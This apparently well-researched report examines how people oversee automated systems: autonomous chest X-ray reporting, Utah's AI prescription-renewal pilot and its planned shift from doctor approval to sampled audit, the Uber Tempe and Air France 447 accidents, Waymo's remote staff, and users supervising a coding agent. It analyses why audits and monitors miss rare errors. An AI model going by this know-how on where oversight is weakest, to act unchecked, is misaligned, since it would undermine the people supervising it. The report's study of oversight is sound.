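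Radiologists identified 87.2% of the remarkable images in their reports, so they missed far more than the software did at any of these settings. But when the researchers set the software to miss about as many images as the radiologists did, it made more critical misses, and its mistakes were potentially more severe on average. Plesner thought this was because radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's situation, which the software doesn't do.

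#### Miss rates and wrong reports

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, an earlier Danish study by Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), tested ChestLink on images from 1,529 patients at four hospitals and compared its output with the judgement of three specialist radiologists. ChestLink missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal images, including 1 of 617 that the specialists considered critical. It correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal images (28%), but these were only 7.8% of all the images.

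The original hospital reports missed 28% of the abnormal images and 6.5% of the critical ones. Some of those misses were probably minor findings that the radiologist saw no reason to mention, so the comparison may overstate the software's advantage, but the gap for critical findings is still large.

ChestLink missed fewer than 1% of the abnormal images, but about 1 in 13 of the reports it would have issued would have been wrong, because 10 of the 130 images it classified as normal were abnormal. The proportion was so high because nearly three-quarters of these hospital patients had an abnormal image.

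Results from primary care were better. Keski-Filppula and colleagues (2022) ran ChestLink on 10,000 chest X-rays of Finnish patients, of which 9,579 met the study's criteria. Oxipit reports that, among these, the software detected 99.8% of the abnormal images and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones. This amounts to about 1,700 reports, of which roughly 10 would have been wrong. However, two radiologists re-examined an image only when ChestLink called it normal and the original report disagreed. If the software and the original radiologist had both missed a tumour, the image would have counted as correctly cleared. At least one of the researchers was also affiliated with Oxipit.

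*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of this kind of software. The table combines four of them with the two ChestLink studies. The percentages come from published counts or, where a study didn't publish them, from counts that Vasilev and colleagues reconstructed.

| Setting | Abnormal images missed | Share of all images classed as normal | Share of those that were abnormal |
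|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals (ChestLink) | 0.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Finnish primary care (ChestLink) | 0.2% | about 18% | about 0.6% |
| A Singapore hospital | 2.4% | 28.6% | 5.0% |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 3.8% | 71.5% | 0.08% |
| Indian healthcare system | 33.3% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| Preventive screening in Moscow | 0.1% | 54.8% | 0.09% |

The Indian result shows how misleading the last column can be on its own. Only 1 in 1,000 of the images that the software classed as normal was abnormal, yet it missed a third of all the abnormalities. Because 0.3% of the images were abnormal, software that called every image normal would have been right 99.7% of the time.

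Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such software is ready for clinical practice, but note that trials under real conditions are scarce. Only 2 of the 11 studies were prospective. The only large study in real conditions was the Moscow one, which Vasilev also led. It reports no false alarms among 315,201 normal images, a result so unlike those of most other studies that it needs an explanation. The review also lists ChestLink as having sorted 28% of all images in Denmark, when it sorted 28% of the normal ones.

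#### What an auditor would see

When a radiologist reads every image, a hospital can compare the software's reports with the radiologist's. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out that hospitals lose this check once radiologists stop reading the images that the software clears. They suggest having radiologists report a random selection of those images. They add that waiting for doctors to report harm probably wouldn't be enough, because people seldom report problems with medical devices.

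How often an auditor encounters errors depends heavily on the setting. Suppose a radiologist audits 100 cleared images a month. At the Danish hospitals' error rate, each month's sample would contain seven or eight errors, enough to keep the radiologist looking. At the error rate from visa screening, the samples would contain about one error a year. Judging by the laboratory and mammography experiments, the radiologist would often miss it, because such errors are so rare and because the software has already labeled the image normal.

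Auditing removes the time pressure of live monitoring, but rare errors are still hard to notice. Audits also provide less information as the software improves. If a year of audits finds no errors, the hospital can't tell whether the software was right or the auditor was inattentive. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* includes the findings of human review and the failures that audits uncover among the evidence that on-the-loop systems can produce, but neither would show how many errors the auditor missed.

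Removing normal images may help radiologists with the images that remain. In the visa screening data, abnormal images would rise from 1.5% to about 5% of a radiologist's work, which should make radiologists less likely to miss them. Nash and colleagues also warn that radiologists who rarely see a normal image may become less confident about calling one normal, and that a list made up mostly of difficult cases may tire them. They suggest mixing some normal images back in. No one has measured the size of these effects in a department that uses autonomous reporting.

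#### Current use

ChestLink has a European class IIb certificate, which allows its sale for autonomous use across the European Economic Area. The Swedish imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 (Sectra, 2026). Oxipit reports that Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, has adopted the software. But a hospital can use such software to sort its worklist while radiologists still read every X-ray. Sectra's announcement doesn't include the number of hospitals that let ChestLink issue reports alone, and independent figures are scarce.

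According to Nash and colleagues, UK radiation rules currently require a human to sign the final report, so British hospitals can't leave reporting to AI alone. The rules also define a report as a clinical evaluation, which must consider why the patient needed the image. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal.

RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* describes a more cautious proposal that came out of the 2023 Danish study. Hospitals would introduce the software while radiologists continued to review the images it had cleared. This review would measure the software's errors in routine use if the radiologists read those images properly. Hardian Health's description of the ChestLink audits gives neither a sample size nor results, so there is no public evidence of how many errors the auditors find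 or how carefully they look.

### A reported absence of oversight

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. If that is typical, most systems have no supervisor, which is a bigger problem than whether supervisors are attentive.

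The claim is hard to check because Yesil, a doctor who runs a health AI website, doesn't give the review's title, authors or journal. Yesil mentions Australia's medical regulator and a six-point checklist for governing clinical AI, so the review may be by an Australian team. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, July 2026) reviews research on a similar subject, but nothing in Yesil's summary identifies it as the source.

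Yesil's headline also overstates the finding. A hospital may have an oversight mechanism that the study doesn't report, especially if the study is mainly about the software's accuracy. Even if the 12 were a random sample of deployments and all of them lacked oversight, as many as a fifth of all deployments could still have it, and Grow Therapy's evidently does.

Until someone identifies the review, the report is best treated as a lead, though it is consistent with interviews by Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, who found that hospitals' monitoring of AI was mostly ad hoc.

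## Utah's planned move from approval to audit of AI prescription renewals

Utah has signed an agreement that sets a schedule for reducing doctors' oversight of a medical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the system, which the company Doctronic has offered to state residents since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for $4 each. At first, doctors approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Later they are to review every renewal after it has been sent, and eventually only a sample. Doctors would then have moved from in the loop to on the loop, and most patients would have no doctor review their case.

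State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah can waive its own rules for companies that test new technology in its "regulatory sandbox", and it did so for Doctronic.

### How the AI handles a request

The procedure appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The patient first proves their identity through an outside verification service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, dose and name from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, a US network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

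The AI then asks the patient about:

- the drug, its dose and how often they take it
- the condition it treats, and whether it is working
- side effects and current symptoms
- other medicines, supplements and allergies
- recent illnesses, and whether they have had the blood tests the drug calls for

If the patient's answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and a patient can have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician. The AI refers a case to a doctor licensed in Utah if the answers conflict, fall outside the guidelines or suggest a complication. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists know which renewals come from the AI and can refer them too.

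The original list had 192 drugs. Many are low-risk, including vitamins, antihistamines and laxatives, but the list also had antidepressants, diabetes drugs and oral blood thinners such as apixaban. It excluded controlled substances.

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The study was weak evidence about renewals, because treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still right for a patient.

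### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Approval |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Full audit |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Sampled audit |

Phase three also includes a quarterly analysis of the cases the AI referred to doctors. A language model is to check every conversation throughout, so the plan combines audit with intervention by exception.

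Some published accounts of these phases differ from the signed agreement. Dinsmore and IT Brief UK describe the first phase as covering 250 prescriptions in each drug class, whereas the agreement sets a total of 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that phase two will check 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires doctors to review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients. The state can amend the plan in writing, but the signed version applies unless it has done so.

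The counting method matters because the drug list has nine classes. Requiring 250 prescriptions in each would mean 2,250 approvals before the whole list could move to phase two.

The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch, when Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were "still humans in the loop". The state does not appear to have announced a move to phase two since then. The 12-month agreement allowed one extension of up to another 12 months. The state has presumably granted that extension, since Nonalgorithmic described the service as available in November.

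By then the pilot had probably passed 250 patients, so that number seems to be a minimum. In its reply to critics, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) wrote that Doctronic must show consistent safety before phase two can begin. The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but does not specify what result would be good enough.

### What the doctors' agreement means

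In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. For every 100 cases, doctors responded roughly as follows, based on Fierce Healthcare's account.

| AI's decision | Doctors' response | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, but second doctor agreed with the AI | 4 |
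| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| Refer | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Refer | Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 9 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Doctronic's better-known figure, 97%, is the share of renewals that either the first or the second doctor thought appropriate.

The second figure can only be higher than the first, because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not accepted. If a second doctor had also reviewed the accepted renewals and objected to a hypothetical 5% of them, only about 86% of renewals would have satisfied both doctors.

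The agreement rate also doesn't measure how well the doctors catch errors. A doctor who approved everything would agree with the AI 100% of the time. These doctors evidently didn't do that, since they questioned 9% of the renewals, but nobody has reported testing them with planted errors. The doctors also work for Doctronic, which wants full automation, and frequent objections would delay that.

The State of Utah reported in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the state medical licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This comparison is useful because doctors often disagree about borderline cases. But two doctors who read the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong. Their agreement is also weaker evidence if they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view.

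The slides describe the AI's overcaution as good, and it probably is at this stage. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients whom the AI refers unnecessarily, but it would also make the earlier results less informative, because the additional approvals would be cases the AI had previously left to a doctor.

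#### Requests up to September

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the public radio station KUER published them on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the service received 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Among the renewals that doctors reviewed, they flagged 13 for safety concerns after both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

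Fewer than 600 requests, about a quarter of the total, were completed, which is hard to reconcile with an AI that recommends renewal 72% of the time. The 72% may exclude people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that isn't on the list. If many of the other 1,700 requests went to doctors, the system saves much less work than the 72% suggests.

The 13 flagged renewals are consistent with the 97% agreement figure. They would be 2.2% of the total if doctors reviewed about 600 renewals, and closer to 3% if they reviewed fewer. The 13 safety concerns may therefore be largely the same cases as the 3% in which doctors disagreed with the AI.

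The severity of those cases is less clear. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements up to then as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Doctronic itself supplied the analysis of those disagreements, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

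In phase one, a doctor could stop all 13 renewals before the pharmacy received them. In phase two, a doctor would see all 13, but possibly after the patient had collected the drug. In phase three, a random 10% sample would contain one or two of them on average, with about a one-in-four chance of containing none (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). With a 5% sample, that chance rises to about one in two.

### How much a clean record can show

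Suppose that Doctronic's doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how bad the software could still be. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

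For 250 cases the limit is 1.2%, or 1 in 83. For 1,000 cases it is 0.3%, or 1 in 333.

The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a share *c* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*nc*). In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, doctors who checked AI-drafted messages missed about two-thirds of the faulty ones. The last column uses that miss rate, although checking a renewal may be easier or harder.

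| Cases with no serious error found | Highest plausible rate if reviewers catch every error | If they catch a third |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.72% |

Using approval as the test for moving to audit has a particular weakness. An inattentive reviewer makes the software look safer, so the reviewing stops sooner.

Even a perfect reviewer would learn little about individual drugs, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs average little more than one patient per drug. If only 10 of the patients take a blood thinner and the AI makes no mistakes with them, its error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. Some accounts describe a review of 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which is a stronger test than the one the state signed. If the AI made no mistakes in that review, its plausible error rate would be at most 1.2% in every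 class.

#### Sampling in phase three

An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals is harder to find by sampling. Doctors would have to review about 3,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The AI would have issued 30,000 renewals by then if doctors reviewed 10% of them, or 60,000 if they reviewed 5%. With the 10% sample, about 30 patients would have received a wrong renewal, and on average 27 of those renewals would not have been reviewed.

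At the pace of the first nine months, the AI completes fewer than 800 renewals a year, so reaching 30,000 would take more than 37 years. A service that handled 10,000 a month would reach that number in three months. Sampling therefore suits a large service better than a pilot, although a large service also exposes more people to a fault before anyone notices it.

Detecting a more common fault, one that affects 1 renewal in 100, takes only about 300 reviewed cases, or 3,000 renewals if 10% are reviewed. Reviewers could also learn more from the same amount of work by choosing more cases that involve riskier drugs, much as Grow Therapy's clinicians concentrate on low-scoring chats.

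Delayed review matters less for many of these drugs than it would for an injection. If a doctor reviews the renewal of a 90-day supply of blood pressure tablets the next day and finds a mistake, the patient can stop after one or two tablets. But the agreement sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two, and with monthly reviews in phase three, a patient could finish a 30-day supply before anyone reviewed the renewal.

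A pharmacist still handles each prescription before the patient gets it, and may catch a dangerous combination or an unusual dose. But pharmacists usually can't see the patient's conversation with the AI or recent blood tests, so they will rarely catch errors that only those would reveal. Doctronic must also tell the state when it learns that a renewal has harmed a patient, but patients who become ill may go to their own doctor and never tell the company.

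### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. Associated Press reporter Perrone (2026) writes in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that eleven members called for a halt, citing the risk of automatically renewing drugs with side effects and interactions. Perrone adds that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot is a doctor.

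Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that patients' histories have often changed when they come back after six months. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," Smith said, speaking personally. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition, and that agreement rates alone don't establish safety.

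This objection applies even to correct renewals, because a renewal can replace a visit at which a doctor would have noticed something unrelated to the drug. Reviewing the AI's renewals, before or after they go out, would not show what was missed.

The state refused to suspend the pilot, answering mainly that a doctor approves every renewal in phase one. This is true but has little bearing on phases two and three, which worry the critics most. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

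#### How doctors already renew prescriptions

The state made a better argument in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026). Ordinary renewals often go through a queue, where a covering doctor approves them with little attention to recent tests or changes in the patient's health. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval, in some cases for up to 30 days. Some patients have no doctor to ask, and the memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults lack a primary care provider.

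If doctors already approve renewals with little scrutiny, replacing their approval with a careful set of questions and an audit might improve care, because the AI asks every patient about side effects. But the state has no figures on how thoroughly doctors review renewals, so nobody can say whether the AI makes more or fewer mistakes than they do. The memorandum also acknowledges that pharmacists and emergency doctors have information the AI lacks, because they can see the patient in person, and that missing records matter most for long-term conditions.

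### Missing laboratory results

In August 2026, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues published a critique of the pilot in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They point out that public documents don't show the AI has access to patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes, and write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic).

The AI asks whether patients have had the blood tests they need, but a patient may truthfully answer yes without knowing that a result was abnormal. Suppose a patient takes spironolactone, a heart drug on the list that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Their last test showed high potassium, but they haven't read the clinic's message about it. They tell the AI that they feel well and have had the test, and it recommends a renewal.

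A doctor given the same history would probably make the same mistake, whether approving or auditing the renewal, unless they asked for the result first. Doctors asked for more information on 9% of recommended renewals, so approval offers some protection, but giving the AI and the doctor access to the record would offer much more.

The state considered requiring access to patients' records but decided against it because this would exclude patients whose records are unavailable. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and that the company note the reason if they decline. The state argued that the drug list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

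That argument is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes spironolactone and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust according to blood tests. The same memorandum proposes requiring laboratory results before the AI can renew apixaban or the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposes questions about bleeding before each refill of a blood thinner, regular doctor visits for several drugs, and the removal of flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The state's slides report that one drug has since come off the list, presumably flecainide. These rules address the critics' concern more than the phases do, because they give the AI information it would otherwise lack.

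### Responsibility for a wrong renewal

Jaiswal and colleagues also argue that automation makes responsibility harder to trace. When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence and an insurer. If the AI system makes the error, responsibility could fall on the developer, a doctor who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms of service.

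Prescriptions will still carry a doctor's name, which Drug Topics (2026) reports will be that of a Doctronic physician. Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division won't discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. It would be unfair to punish doctors for cases they never saw, but a pharmacist or patient could easily assume from the name that a doctor had made the decision.

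Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the state proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, and its slides list clearer terms among the pilot's improvements. Jaiswal and colleagues still described a cap on damages and compulsory arbitration in August, so either the changes were incomplete or they had read an older version of the terms. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for the AI. If the insurer has to pay for mistakes, the company has a financial reason to look for them, which could matter more in phase three than the sample size.

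### Other Utah pilots

Utah has approved further pilots, although the first has not yet reached phase two. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that a second company, Legion Health, received permission to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. In the same article, law professor Michelle Mello considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk but warns of "scope creep", in which approving one narrow use quickly leads to approving many others.

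In October 2026 the state announced more pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Mello had earlier criticised the lack of any plan to evaluate Doctronic independently, so the evaluators are an improvement. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names the companies Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic and Legion.

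KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that the acne pilot lets an AI system issue a patient's first prescription for a condition and requires doctors to review every case. A first prescription needs more scrutiny than a renewal because no doctor has already examined the patient, chosen the drug and seen how the patient tolerates it. The requirement keeps doctors in the loop only if the review happens before the prescription is issued.

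## Accidents and usage records from other industries

Published records of medical AI include counts of what supervisors approved or flagged, but rarely show where they were looking. Transport investigators sometimes know more, because test cars carry cameras and aircraft carry flight recorders.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data, cabin video and phone records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

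Uber's software did all the driving on a mapped route. An operator in the driver's seat had to monitor it live, watching the road with hands hovering over the wheel, and take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
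| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculated that a collision was imminent and held off braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
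| 0.02 | Disengaged | Began to steer, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when it began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would only slow gently. Uber thus left the operator to deal with the emergencies its software handled worst, as Bainbridge had warned designers would do.

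Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking system, partly because its radar might interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but independent track tests also found that the standard car could avoid such a collision or slow down substantially.

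#### What the operator was doing

The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. One of these looks lasted 26.5 seconds, and 23 occurred in roughly the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

The reason the operator wasn't watching is less clear. The NTSB called the distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is plausible because the operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The vigilance decrement fits less well, because the streaming began at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so the operator hadn't first grown tired of watching. Some people also use their phones while driving ordinary cars, and one crash can't show how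 much the automation added to that temptation.

#### How the NTSB divided responsibility

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because of distraction by the phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

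The formal verdict therefore names the operator first, but more than half of the NTSB's 19 findings concern Uber's technology or management. Uber filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using phones, then dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The true number may have been much higher, because Uber usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed this operator's video, and the company had given the operator a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

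About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also called this decision "automation complacency", since Uber made it when testing seemed to be going well. A hospital could make the same mistake by cutting its auditors after they found nothing for a year.

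The NTSB doesn't determine legal liability. The Independent reports that prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and that the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and corrected the software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the corrected software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, at a point when the real operator had been looking at the phone.

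### Air France Flight 447

An attentive supervisor may still take over badly. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The airspeed readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots to fly by hand while the captain was out of the cockpit. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators' finding that the pilots made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

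The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and the pilots needed to lower the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without the pilots recognising the problem, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board (AeroSafety World, 2012).

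The accident illustrates Bainbridge's point that people take over when the job has just become unusually hard. The pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable instruments, and they no longer understood what the aircraft was doing. The accident also shows that an alarm can sound for nearly a minute without making clear what people need to do.

The autopilot disconnected openly and the pilots knew they had control, so the accident is not an example of poor vigilance. AVweb reports that neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, which means it is not a clear example of fading skill either.

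Approving every autopilot action since take-off wouldn't have solved the problem, because the pilots would still have had no practice at hand-flying in those conditions. A nurse who has only approved heparin doses recommended by software would be similarly unprepared if the software failed, though the nurse would have a printed table and probably hours to use it.

### Why accident reports can't give a rate

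French investigators also examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which Airbus crews had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise and continued safely. Few people outside the industry would have heard of those flights if Flight 447 had not crashed. When a supervisor prevents an accident, there is usually no investigation.

Suppose that *H* dangerous situations arise and supervisors catch a share *c* of them in time. If every miss causes an accident, then

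accidents = *H* × (1 − *c*)

Ten accidents could result from 20 dangerous situations with half of them caught, or from 10,000 with 99.9% caught, and the accident reports might look identical. Many misses also end harmlessly by luck, which makes it even harder to estimate from accidents what share of dangerous situations was caught.

The same problem limits what the reports can show about distraction. If all Uber's operators looked down 34% of the time, the operator would be looking down in about a third of randomly timed crashes, even if watching the road made no difference. The conclusion that phone use contributed to the Tempe crash therefore rests on the NTSB's calculation that an attentive operator would have had time to react.

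Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In one, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. If the car had hit nothing, there would have been no crash to list. Operators also marked hazardous takeovers on the tablet, and a hospital would need a similar log. But that log would still omit any danger that an operator didn't notice and that caused no harm.

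### Drivers' attention in ordinary use

Studies that record all of someone's driving avoid part of this problem. In one published in 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave 20 volunteers cars with different levels of automation for four weeks. Ten of the cars could control their speed and steer within a lane, but the driver still had to supervise. After a month, drivers using this system were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

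This is better evidence of attention declining as people get used to automation than a crash is, because it includes all the uneventful trips. But it covers only ten drivers, and a driver with both hands off the wheel may still see a hazard in time.

A 2019 study by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT was more reassuring. They recorded 21 Tesla cars over about 323,000 miles, with Autopilot on for roughly a third of those miles, and reviewed nearly 19,000 occasions when it was switched off. They concluded that drivers remained fairly vigilant, in that they responded to difficult situations. But because the analysis started from moments when drivers had taken over, it would have missed hazards they never noticed. This is the opposite bias to that of accident reports.

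Neither study measured a catch rate, which would require independent reviewers to mark every moment in the road video that called for a takeover.

### Robotaxis and their remote staff

Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat or watching continuously from elsewhere. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff respond to requests from the car's software and give advice that the software can reject. This is a form of intervention by exception in which the software determines when staff are involved.

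In February 2026 about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. The cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so even if they were never idle, they would average less than two minutes per ride.

The service has since grown. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September in California alone. Waymo does not seem to have published a newer staffing figure.

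Usage records provide the denominators that accident reports lack, but not the numerators needed to calculate rates. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote staff help their cars. All seven refused to say, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how often the cars request help, let alone how often the staff's answers are wrong.

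In at least one case, a remote agent gave a Waymo car the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, the car passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin, Texas, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had correctly stopped, but after other vehicles passed the bus, its software prompted a remote agent to say whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The agent said no and the car drove on, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

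The software had picked out the right case and sent the agent a specific question, so the agent didn't have to stay alert for a rare signal. Flagging a case doesn't guarantee that a person will judge it correctly, and here the agent's answer made the outcome worse. The investigation is still preliminary. Markey's office suggested that the connection may have been delayed or that the agent may not have had a US driving licence, but it had no evidence for either. Waymo has blamed a software fault for some other cases in which its cars passed school buses.

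Waymo can manage with so few staff partly because its cars can usually pull over if they lose contact with a remote agent. Some medical devices have no equally safe way to stop. Remote staff also can't help with a danger that the software doesn't recognise in time. In Tempe, Uber's software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have been too late to consult remote staff.

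### How programmers supervise coding agents

Coding agents provide the largest public record of people moving from approval to monitoring. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands. Under its original settings, it asked the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how users supervised it in late 2025 and early 2026. A "turn" is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

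| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let all actions run without approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than a loss of interest. Newer users check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. If people stopped watching once they had handed over control, we would expect them to interrupt less often.

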